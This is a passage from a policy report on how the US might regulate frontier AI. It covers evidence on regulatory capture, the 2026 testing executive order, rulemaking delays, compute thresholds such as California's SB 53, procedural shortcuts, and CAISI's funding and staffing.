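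Other research suggests that business influence is smaller. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited and rejected comments from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect the rule in court. Computational studies of large numbers of comments have found at best a weak association between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

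The two best-known studies of the revolving door reach nearly opposite conclusions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied US patent examiners who later joined law firms that represent patent applicants. These examiners had granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient toward other possible employers, especially when those firms were hiring. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests lower quality. This evidence nearly meets the full test for capture. The main gap is that examiners may have been lenient without any firm asking them to be.

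In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Lawyers who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher than the others, for example by winning larger damages. However, there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

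The type of work may explain the difference. A patent examiner who rejects an application annoys a potential employer, while an SEC lawyer who wins a hard case demonstrates a skill that defense firms sell. An AI agency would have both kinds of job. A tester who finds that a model can evade its safeguards would impress most developers. An official who decides how long to delay that model's release would have fewer ways to impress them without being accommodating.

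### What AI companies have done so far

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed experts about industry influence on US AI policy. They held 17 interviews with people in government, universities and civil society, and none with current employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. The interviewees most often mentioned the following channels:

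| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Releasing or withholding information selectively | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Only one interviewee discussed information overload. Most interviewees worried about industry influence but did not think companies had captured US policy. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and they predate the state laws and the 2026 order. Wei and colleagues also cite an analysis of lobbying disclosures in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85% of the 2023 total.

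In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They acknowledge that this does not measure how much capture occurs. Their list is much broader than the test above, since one of its most common categories covers violations and contentious interpretations of laws such as copyright and privacy law, and a company can break a rule without changing it.

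Tran and colleagues offer more direct evidence about AI policymaking. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of the same length, civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, universities 2.4 times as many, and trade associations, which often speak for businesses, 1.7 times as many. These results suggest that businesses were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence in their comments.

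This is evidence against information overload through public comments, but there are other possible explanations. A comment can contain a lot of technical detail without citing anything, and companies that can arrange private meetings have less need to write persuasive comments. The study also measures only what commenters sent, not what agencies did with it.

Companies' election spending is easier to document. AI super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates, spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is almost eight times what CAISI receives in a year.

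The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

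The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest general election races also lost.

Leading the Future's spending against Bores may have deterred other legislators from writing AI bills, an effect that no election result would reveal. The threat of such spending can work even if it is rarely carried out. But nobody has shown that legislators reacted this way, and Bores also received a lot of money from the other side.

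Support for stricter rules can also be self-interested. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. Another thought this made little sense for frontier AI, because a company that can afford a billion-dollar training run can afford to comply. Whether a rule puts competitors at a disadvantage probably depends on its details. A $5 million testing requirement would hardly matter to a frontier developer, but it could exclude a startup if the compute threshold were low enough for the rule to apply to startups.

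### The June 2026 executive order

The voluntary testing order of June 2, 2026 is the best-known recent case in which industry figures seem to have changed federal AI policy. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), President Trump planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 that would have given the government up to 90 days of access to certain frontier models before their public release. The final order reduced this to 30 days.

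The White House had shared the draft with companies late on May 19, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that between the night of May 20 and the next morning, Trump spoke with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March. Semafor, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, said industry figures including these three persuaded the White House to call off the signing.

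The test for capture requires more than this sequence of events.

| Part of the test | What the public record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The order's stated aims are innovation and security | How much time the government needs to test a model |
| Shift | The access period fell from 90 days to 30 | Whether the public lost more in security than it gained in faster releases |
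| Cause | Three industry figures spoke with Trump just before the postponement | Whether they asked for a shorter period, and whether Trump would have cut it anyway |

The biggest gap is the lack of a benchmark, since no statute on frontier AI says how long the government should have to examine a model. Even the draft's meaning is uncertain, because SiliconANGLE describes its 90 days as a minimum while Akin Gump describes them as a maximum. A shorter period could help security because the order is voluntary and more developers might take part. If two of six developers would accept a 90-day wait and all six would accept 30 days, officials could examine models from all six under the shorter period. But this would be little use if a serious test takes 60 days.

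The cause of the delay is also uncertain. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation." If so, the phone calls may have given him a reason to do what he already preferred. The industry was not united either, as Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored the voluntary vetting system.

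Capture also requires a consistent or repeated shift, so one order is not enough to show it. A later event might be part of such a shift. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that in the autumn Zuckerberg proposed and then drafted a voluntary AI accord that several companies made with Trump. But PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry still reeling in late June from the administration's plans to vet models. The industry would probably have been less surprised by those plans if it had captured the White House.

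Industry influence is therefore likely, but the evidence does not establish capture. Notice-and-comment rulemaking would have put the companies' objections and the reasons for choosing 30 days on the public record. A President can issue an executive order without disclosing either, and the public generally cannot request White House records until at least five years after the President leaves office.

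### Weak rules and missing rules

An industry can use its influence to weaken or prevent a rule, and leaving AI unregulated gives it that result. Some critics still see the danger of capture as a reason not to regulate AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that regulation tends to drift toward the preferences of concentrated industries, especially where technology changes quickly and companies know more than their regulators. Frontier AI fits this description well.

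Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture". Stigler and other early writers worried mainly about companies using regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think industry pressure to reduce regulation is now considerably more common. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried that industry would obtain weak AI rules or none, and only three discussed rules that would keep out competitors.

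Preemption is one way capture could happen. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. A federal AI law could similarly replace California's and New York's duties with weaker ones. But preemption is not necessarily capture. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft from June 2026, would suspend state laws on model development for three years while requiring large developers to publish risk frameworks and undergo independent verification. Calling the draft capture would require showing that its federal duties protected the public less than the state laws they displaced, and that industry had brought this about.

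Capture is even harder to prove when Congress passes nothing, because a bill can also fail when the two chambers disagree or the President threatens a veto. Carpenter and Moss add that deregulation through elected officials is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have had repeated chances to reject it. The case for capture would be clearer if an AI agency with a statutory duty to issue a testing rule met privately with developers for a year and then missed its deadline without explanation.

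*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a different objection to a central AI regulator. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades, but many other special interests might try to influence the agency. For instance, a profession that feared automation might demand safety tests whose real purpose was to delay competing AI products. The test for capture also works for these groups if one substitutes their interests for the industry's.

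Abolishing an agency makes little sense if the complaint is that companies have made it too weak. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had overseen offshore drilling, and created new bodies to do its work. Moss and Carpenter note that capture only partly explained the agency's failures, because elected officials had given it aims that could conflict.

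### Which safeguards are worth having

No safeguard against capture has very strong evidence behind it. Most of the evidence comes from case studies of agencies that resisted industry pressure, and these agencies may have differed from captured ones in ways other than their safeguards. Congress should therefore give some preference to safeguards that are cheap or would be useful even if they didn't reduce capture.

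There is reasonable support for using public advocates, people or offices that represent consumers before a regulator. Moss and Carpenter report research by Daniel Schwarcz suggesting that these programs work best when the advocates share a clear purpose and have both expertise and public legitimacy. For AI, an advocate's office would need technical staff and security clearances to challenge a secret test. It would also need to be involved before the agency publishes a proposal, the stage at which public interest groups were almost absent from the air pollution rules.

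State officials could also help counter industry influence. Susan Webb Yackee's research on the Department of Transportation suggests that comments from state and local governments may offset those from business. California and New York will receive reports of AI incidents, so their officials would have evidence that did not come from lobbyists, although companies would still have written the reports.

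Disclosing contacts is easy, but it probably does little by itself. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to limit industry influence. Federal lobbying reports list spending and general subjects, but not what a company asked a particular official to change. An AI statute could require the agency to publish a log of each outside contact about a rule, including the change requested, from the time drafting begins. Advocates and judges could then see whether the agency adopted a developer's wording, though the log would not stop developers from asking for weaker tests.

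Cooling-off periods have more mixed support. Federal law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but it does not usually stop them from taking a job with a company it regulates. A broader ban might have prevented some of the leniency among patent examiners, but it might also have discouraged the SEC's most ambitious lawyers from joining. An AI agency would have even more trouble recruiting if its specialists could not return to the industry. The studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers did not directly test a cooling-off rule. A narrow rule seems best. Officials who decide whether a company may release a model could not work for that company for a year or two, while ordinary testers would only have to avoid handling a company's models during job talks with it.

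Outside review can catch decisions that the agency cannot justify. Courts are fairly well protected from industry pressure because federal judges have life tenure, but they can act only after somebody sues. A developer can easily show that a strict rule harms it, while a member of the public may not be able to show enough personal injury to sue over a lax rule that slightly raises the risk of a pandemic. Like fire alarm oversight, court review is therefore better at catching rules that are too strict than rules that are too lax, unless Congress gives somebody else, such as state attorneys general, a right to sue. Independent audits could also help, though auditors paid by developers have a reason to be lenient.

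Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs is hard for one industry to capture because it reviews rules on every subject. They want it to examine agencies' failures to act too, which would address corrosive capture. But the office answers to the President, and industry figures objected to the order at the White House in May 2026. Its review would be a poor safeguard against companies that already had the President's attention.

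Publicity seems to reduce capture when the public can see the problem. Moss and Carpenter cite evidence that mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicized disasters, and that members of Congress in the early twentieth century changed how they voted after journalists exposed abuses. Journalists can do much less when safety tests are secret. An AI statute could require the agency to publish a summary of every test it accepts, with dangerous details removed, so that outside researchers could point out weak tests before a disaster happened.

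## How fast an agency can make and revise a rule

Contact logs, public advocates and outside audits add work to a rulemaking. If they made an agency as slow as Congress, there would be much less reason to delegate AI rules. Federal agencies finish many rules within a year, but the most important ones often take three years or more, and a rule on frontier models would probably be one of those.

### How long rules take

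Legal scholars call the slowing of rulemaking "ossification". McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argues that extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies were starting to look for ways to avoid it. In the 1960s, the Federal Trade Commission generally took one to two years to turn a proposal into a final rule. McGarity thought an average rule might later take five years.

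*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) uses 2,718 rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990 to compare the years before 1976 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in.

| Share of rules finished after the proposal | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Within about 200 days | 80% | 40% |
| Within one year | 90% | 65% |
| Within two years | Over 90% | 90% |

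Rules took longer in the later period. But fewer than 1% took five years, and the department issued over 50% more rules a year than before and finished about 88% of the rules it proposed. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem is fairly weak.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replies that they studied Interior Department rules, most of which were routine, while ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes. They also timed each rule only from the published proposal, which leaves out the drafting. In Wagner and colleagues' study of 90 air pollution rules, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent an average of 4 years on a rule before proposing it and 1.5 years afterward.

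Pierce uses that ratio to suggest that most of the Interior Department's rules really took six to eight years. This is hard to believe, because changing a national park's rules takes much less research than setting a limit on toxic emissions. But Pierce is right about which rules matter for frontier AI. A frontier AI rule would be expensive, technical and controversial, so the air pollution rules are a better guide than the Interior Department's.

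Other averages fall in between. Public Citizen's *‘Midnight Rules’ Take Years to Cross the Finish Line* found that rules finished during a presidential transition took an average of 3.6 years to complete. Other rules took 2.8 years, including 115 days of White House review. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) gives an average of more than four years for rules that began with an advance notice, a request for comments before the agency has a proposal.

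It is less clear that procedures and lawsuits cause the delay. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that procedural constraints may speed rules up, though this effect may fade or reverse for rules that have already taken a long time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) called their work the most sophisticated test of ossification so far, but suggested that White House review can slow a rule somewhat once it is already delayed for other reasons.

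How long a rule takes seems to depend a lot on its subject. After 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but fewer than 60% of its rules on endangered species, which involve difficult science and anger landowners. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), an analysis of more than 11,000 rules, argues that agencies also hurry when the political climate favors a rule and wait when it does not. Removing procedures would not do much to speed up an AI agency that was waiting for the next election.

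### What changes in the meantime

AI capabilities have been improving faster than they used to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before.

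Index points are hard to interpret, so a more useful measure is the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and Epoch found that their growth sped up by 40% in late 2024. A rate 40% faster than METR's original estimate would mean a doubling about every five months.

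| Length of the rulemaking | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 5 times |
| 2.8 years | 28 times | 105 times |
| 5.5 years | 690 times | 9,400 times |

In February 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If an agency had started a 2.8-year rulemaking then, and the slower trend continued, models could do about two months of skilled work by the time the agency finished. A hacking test built around 12-hour tasks would reveal little about such a model. The bottom row is not a forecast, however, and longer tasks do not translate directly into more danger.

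An election, like new technology, can overtake a rule before an agency finishes it. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of powerful AI models. The department proposed a rule almost 11 months later and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours would work just as well for a more capable model, but compute thresholds age badly.

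### What a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because developers can estimate a model's training computation before training, and officials can check it afterward. But computation only approximates capability, which only approximates risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that rules built on such approximations tend to serve their purpose less well over time, especially as better algorithms let developers build capable models with less computation.

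This has already happened at 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Kaplan (2026) shared data on how Anthropic trains its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The count covers later training as well as the initial run, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10^26.

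Suppose a large developer trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another with 9 × 10^25, and the second is nearly as capable. Under SB 53, the developer has to publish a safety framework because of the first model, but it does not have to publish a risk summary when it releases the second. A company that trained only the second model would not be a frontier developer, so the law's duties would not apply to it even if its model were the best on the market.

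The gap will probably grow. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and about 4.6 × 10^24 after a 2.8-year rulemaking. An agency that started lowering the threshold today would therefore have to guess what the right level would be when the rule took effect.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objects that lowering the threshold to a proposed 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers, who can less easily afford to comply. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times more. Kaplan's article, published two days later, suggests that the gap is often much smaller. Sacks's point about small companies is still a good one, but a revenue test like the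 one in SB 53 would address much of it.

### Fixed numbers, adjustable numbers and capabilities

A legislature can write the threshold into the statute, let an agency change it, or define the covered models by what they can do.

SB 53 takes the first approach, as the 2024 Senate bill did. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes. Only the legislature can make those changes, which gives developers a stable rule, but the department could know for years that the threshold was wrong without being able to correct it.

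The final version of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. But to be covered, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could change that figure. As computation became cheaper, more models would have fallen below $100 million, and the agency could not have kept them covered by changing the compute threshold. Letting an agency update one part of a definition is of little use if another part is fixed and becomes outdated just as fast.

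New York's RAISE Act lets a state office make rules, but this does not necessarily let the office change the Act's threshold. A regulation can usually clarify a definition in a statute but cannot override it. If legislators want an agency to be able to replace a number in a statute, they should write that permission into the statute.

An earlier version of SB 1047 defined the models it covered partly by capability. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024, so a developer could not have escaped it by using better algorithms. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and there could have been disputes over which benchmarks to use. The definition would also have covered more models every year, because small companies eventually match the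 best models of 2024. That would be a flaw in a law aimed at the few most advanced developers, but not in one aimed at any model above a certain level of danger.

Developers have discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use it to set common limits on their own progress. Loss would reflect some gains that a compute threshold misses, such as better algorithms for the first stage. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

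The European Union's AI Act combines all three approaches. It covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate an equally capable model that was trained with less computation, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model should not count. A badly set threshold therefore does less harm, because it only affects whether the Commission or the developer has to make the argument.

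The Commission can also change the number in response to better algorithms or hardware by issuing a "delegated act". The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents national governments) objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three more months. Congress cannot copy this procedure exactly, because it cannot veto a rule without the President. The FRONTIER Act would let officials adjust its threshold in only one direction.

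Congress could still borrow the EU's basic structure. A statute could describe the dangerous capabilities, set an initial compute threshold above which models are presumed to have them, and let the agency change the threshold and designate individual models below it. Designating one model would usually be much quicker than rewriting a rule for the whole industry, though the developer should see the evidence and have a chance to respond.

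### Faster ways to make a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allows several shortcuts, but the fastest ones are also the easiest to attack in court.

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the usual procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must explain its reasons in the rule itself, and courts read the exception narrowly. In 2012, a federal appeals court struck down an EPA rule that let an engine maker keep selling engines that exceeded pollution limits by paying a penalty on each one. The EPA had skipped notice and comment, but the only emergency was the company's own failure to meet the limits. An AI agency could lose in the same way if it relaxed a test without notice and comment so that one developer could launch its product.

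The good-cause exception lets an agency skip advance public comment when it faces a specific and urgent danger. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted that the health department had good cause to do so when it required vaccination of many healthcare workers before winter, when infections were likely to rise. An AI agency would have a decent argument for using the exception if new evidence showed that models just below the threshold were helping novices make pathogens. The fast pace of AI would not be enough on its own, because that reason always applies and would excuse the agency from ever asking for comments.

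Agencies often use good cause to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to comment afterward. This is probably the best shortcut for an emergency. But officials who have already put a rule into effect, and perhaps defended it in public, have less reason to listen to critics. An interim rule can also stay in force for years if nobody makes the agency finish it.

An agency can use a direct final rule for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. It publishes the rule with a date on which it will take effect unless someone submits a significant objection. If someone does, the agency withdraws the rule and starts the normal procedure. This would suit a correction to a test's software or a clearer reporting form. It would not work for lowering a compute threshold, because at least one developer would object.

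The APA also exempts rules to the extent they involve a military or foreign affairs function. An agency might invoke this exception by describing frontier AI as a contest with China. But several courts have required evidence that public comment itself would cause harmful international consequences. A testing rule for American companies would rarely meet that standard.

Congress has separately exempted export controls from the usual rulemaking procedures. In January 2025, the Commerce Department used this exemption to restrict exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The exemption also lets a new administration undo such a rule as quickly as the previous one made it. That May, the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

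Guidance is faster still, because general policy statements and interpretations of existing law need no notice and comment. But guidance cannot create new legal duties, and a court may set it aside if the agency treats it as binding. Kelley and Rogers (2025), in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, criticize federal employment agencies for issuing AI guidance without notice and comment. They argue that the agencies had little technical experience with AI and gave up the chance to learn from people with more. They also note that two of the agencies had released no AI guidance for more than two years, even though nothing in the APA was slowing them down. Kelley represents employers and Rogers runs a division of the Labor Department under President Trump, so neither is a neutral critic of the Biden administration's work.

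Finally, an agency can adopt a technical standard by reference. It could require developers to use a hacking test that CAISI or a private standards body has already published, which at first saves the time of drafting its own. But under the Federal Register's rules, an agency can adopt only a specific edition, so it needs another rulemaking whenever the standard changes. Congress could avoid this by requiring developers to follow CAISI's latest published test. CAISI would then be making binding rules, so the statute should specify how much notice it must give. If the standard came from a private body, developers might dominate the committee that wrote it, and opponents could argue that Congress had given government power to a private group.

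### Deadlines and defaults

A statute can require an agency to finish a rule by a certain date. If the agency misses the deadline, people harmed by the delay can ask a court to order it to act. The lawsuit adds months, and the court generally can't tell the agency what to decide.

Agencies often miss deadlines. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, though many of them had a one-year deadline. Yackee and Yackee suggest that the service may have faced few consequences for missing the deadline, or that the deadline was too hard to meet. They could not separate the rules with a deadline from those without one, so the true rate of compliance may have been higher.

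A default is stronger because it takes effect if the agency does nothing. Under SB 1047's mild default, the original compute threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force if the state agency had not chosen a new one by January 1, 2027. This would have prevented a gap in the law but rewarded any developer that preferred the old threshold and managed to delay the new one.

Congress chose a harsher default in 1984, when it banned the disposal of many hazardous wastes on land unless the EPA set treatment standards by certain dates. Companies that wanted to keep using landfills then had good reason to help the EPA finish on time. An AI statute could halve its threshold every year unless the agency set a different one. Developers who thought this was too strict would have to bring the agency evidence, most of which they already have. But if the agency were unable to act, for example because it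 lacked a quorum, the default would apply to companies that pose little risk. Exempting companies below a certain revenue would limit the damage.

### When Congress cancels a rule

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 can slow down later rules as well as cancel existing ones. Agencies must send their rules to Congress, which then has about 60 days in session to pass a joint resolution of disapproval under a special procedure that prevents a minority of senators from blocking it with a filibuster. If an agency issues a rule near the end of a session, the next session gets a new period to review it.

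Congress mostly uses the Congressional Review Act just after the presidency changes parties, because presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own agencies' rules. An AI rule finished in late 2028 could therefore be overturned in early 2029. This gives agencies a reason to finish important rules by the middle of a president's last year, which shortens the time they have.

After Congress disapproves a rule, the agency cannot issue a new one that is "substantially the same" unless a later law specifically authorizes it. Suppose an agency lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and Congress cancels the change. Two years later, somebody uses a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in a serious attack, and the agency wants to set the threshold at 2 × 10^25. Developers would say that this is substantially the same rule. The agency would answer that the number, the evidence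 and perhaps the exemptions are different. The act does not define the phrase and restricts judicial review, so courts have given little guidance, and a cautious agency might leave the threshold at 10^26.

The ban is not always permanent in practice. In 2017, Congress canceled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that required oil, gas and mining companies to disclose payments to governments. The statute requiring such a rule was still in force, so the commission adopted a looser version in 2020, almost four years later.

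A disapproval under the Congressional Review Act also cancels the whole rule. If an agency put a new threshold, a better biology test and a clearer reporting form in one rule, Congress could not remove the threshold alone, and the agency might have trouble reissuing any of it. Issuing each change as a separate rule would be safer. The AI statute could also exempt routine updates from the act, as Congress did for the Federal Reserve's rules on monetary policy, but members would have to give up an easy way to stop an agency they distrust.

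### What the slower procedure is worth

Slow rulemaking has some benefits. McGarity, though a critic of the delays, has told Congress that notice and comment has the "great virtue" of letting affected people take part, and that it makes the agency explain its decision. Those explanations used to be very short. A 1959 rule for two national parks dealt with the public's views in a single sentence that did not indicate whether anyone had commented. The National Park Service's final rules averaged 849 words before 1976 and 4,014 afterward. Longer explanations give critics and judges more to check, though they are not always better.

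Comments may be especially useful for AI because developers and outside researchers often know things about a model that officials do not. Legislatures that hurry can also make avoidable mistakes. Kelley and Rogers describe how Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in 2024 and on the same day urged the legislature to fix parts of it. Stable rules also help developers, who may plan a training run many months ahead. A threshold that changes halfway through could force a developer to redo its safety work or delay a release. Each revision also gives opponents a new rule to challenge in court, in addition to the late challenges to old rules that *Corner Post* allows.

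These costs are worth accepting only for some decisions. Congress could let the agency lower the threshold or add a test immediately if it published evidence of a specific danger. The change would expire unless the agency then completed notice and comment by a deadline. Six months would be too short, and a year would be more realistic. After 1975, the Interior Department finished only 40% of its rules within 200 days, and White House review alone has averaged nearly four months.

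The agency should not have the same emergency power to weaken a rule. Developers lose money and time if a temporary requirement is unnecessary, but a mistaken temporary exemption could let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can recall. Congress would also need to stop the agency from renewing a temporary rule without new evidence. Otherwise, the agency could avoid notice and comment indefinitely by reissuing the same rule every year.

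## Where an agency can get expertise: its own staff, industry and licensed private verifiers

An agency that can change a test quickly also needs people who notice when the test has stopped working. Congress could fund the agency to hire them, or let it rely on the developers' own specialists or on licensed private verifiers. Using outside experts is usually cheaper, but the agency still needs enough skill to tell when they are wrong.

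### Testing, judging and writing rules

A regulator needs several kinds of expertise, and one person rarely has them all. Suppose a new model might help with cyberattacks:

- Running tests. An engineer gives the model hacking tasks and suitable tools, then works out whether each failure reflects the model's limits or a badly designed task.
- Judging evidence. A reviewer reads the developer's own safety report and might notice that the developer tested an earlier version of the model.
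- Writing enforceable rules. Lawyers and engineers turn "test for dangerous hacking ability" into a requirement that a company can follow and a judge can apply.

Testing is probably the most expensive of these. The think tank IFP explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software built around it, so evaluators must try many setups to find out what the model can do. They must also read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check how it reached its answers. A cheap test can therefore make a dangerous model look safe. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute warned of this in July and said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

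Judging evidence from a test takes fewer resources than running the test, but a reviewer who has never run one may not know what is missing from a report. Writing rules is a separate skill, which CAISI's staff have had little reason to develop because they write only voluntary guidance.

### What CAISI can do now

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to IFP, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computing power. These figures exclude staff on loan from other agencies.

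| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About $15 million, including the loan | £66 million, or about $89 million |
| Staff | Money for about 43 people at most | More than 100 technical staff |
| Leadership | Acting director | Interim director |
| Access to unreleased models | Through voluntary agreements | Through collaboration with developers |

Britain's AI Security Institute says it also has priority access to publicly funded computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October, the British government promised it another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

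Estimates of how much funding CAISI needs vary a lot. IFP estimates that a minimal version would cost $26 million a year, close to the $27 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027. It estimates that doing everything in the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger center costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up.

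Even $84 million might be too little for a regulator. IFP's estimate covers the center's current tasks, so it leaves out inspectors and the lawyers who would write and defend binding rules. It also assumes that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates," which is doubtful when models' abilities double in months.

Pay also limits whom an agency can hire. In December 2025, CAISI advertised for a research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The upper figure is the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and AI companies commonly pay senior researchers several times as much. CAISI can pay some people more because NIST has special authority to exceed the scale for senior scientists. But the House bill that would establish the center in statute would cap how many "critical technical experts" it may hire. Roll Call reported that Representative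 Obernolte proposed removing the cap and then withdrew the proposal.

The government can also borrow outside experts, but the rules are poorly suited to AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examined ways to do this during a national security crisis. One program lets agencies and employers share the cost of loaned staff, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Agencies can hire people from those companies as temporary consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do.

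CAISI also has problems that money would not solve. In April, the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now does both jobs. ABC News also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials there, according to Reuters. Supporters of the change think it could bring the center more attention and funding. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry.

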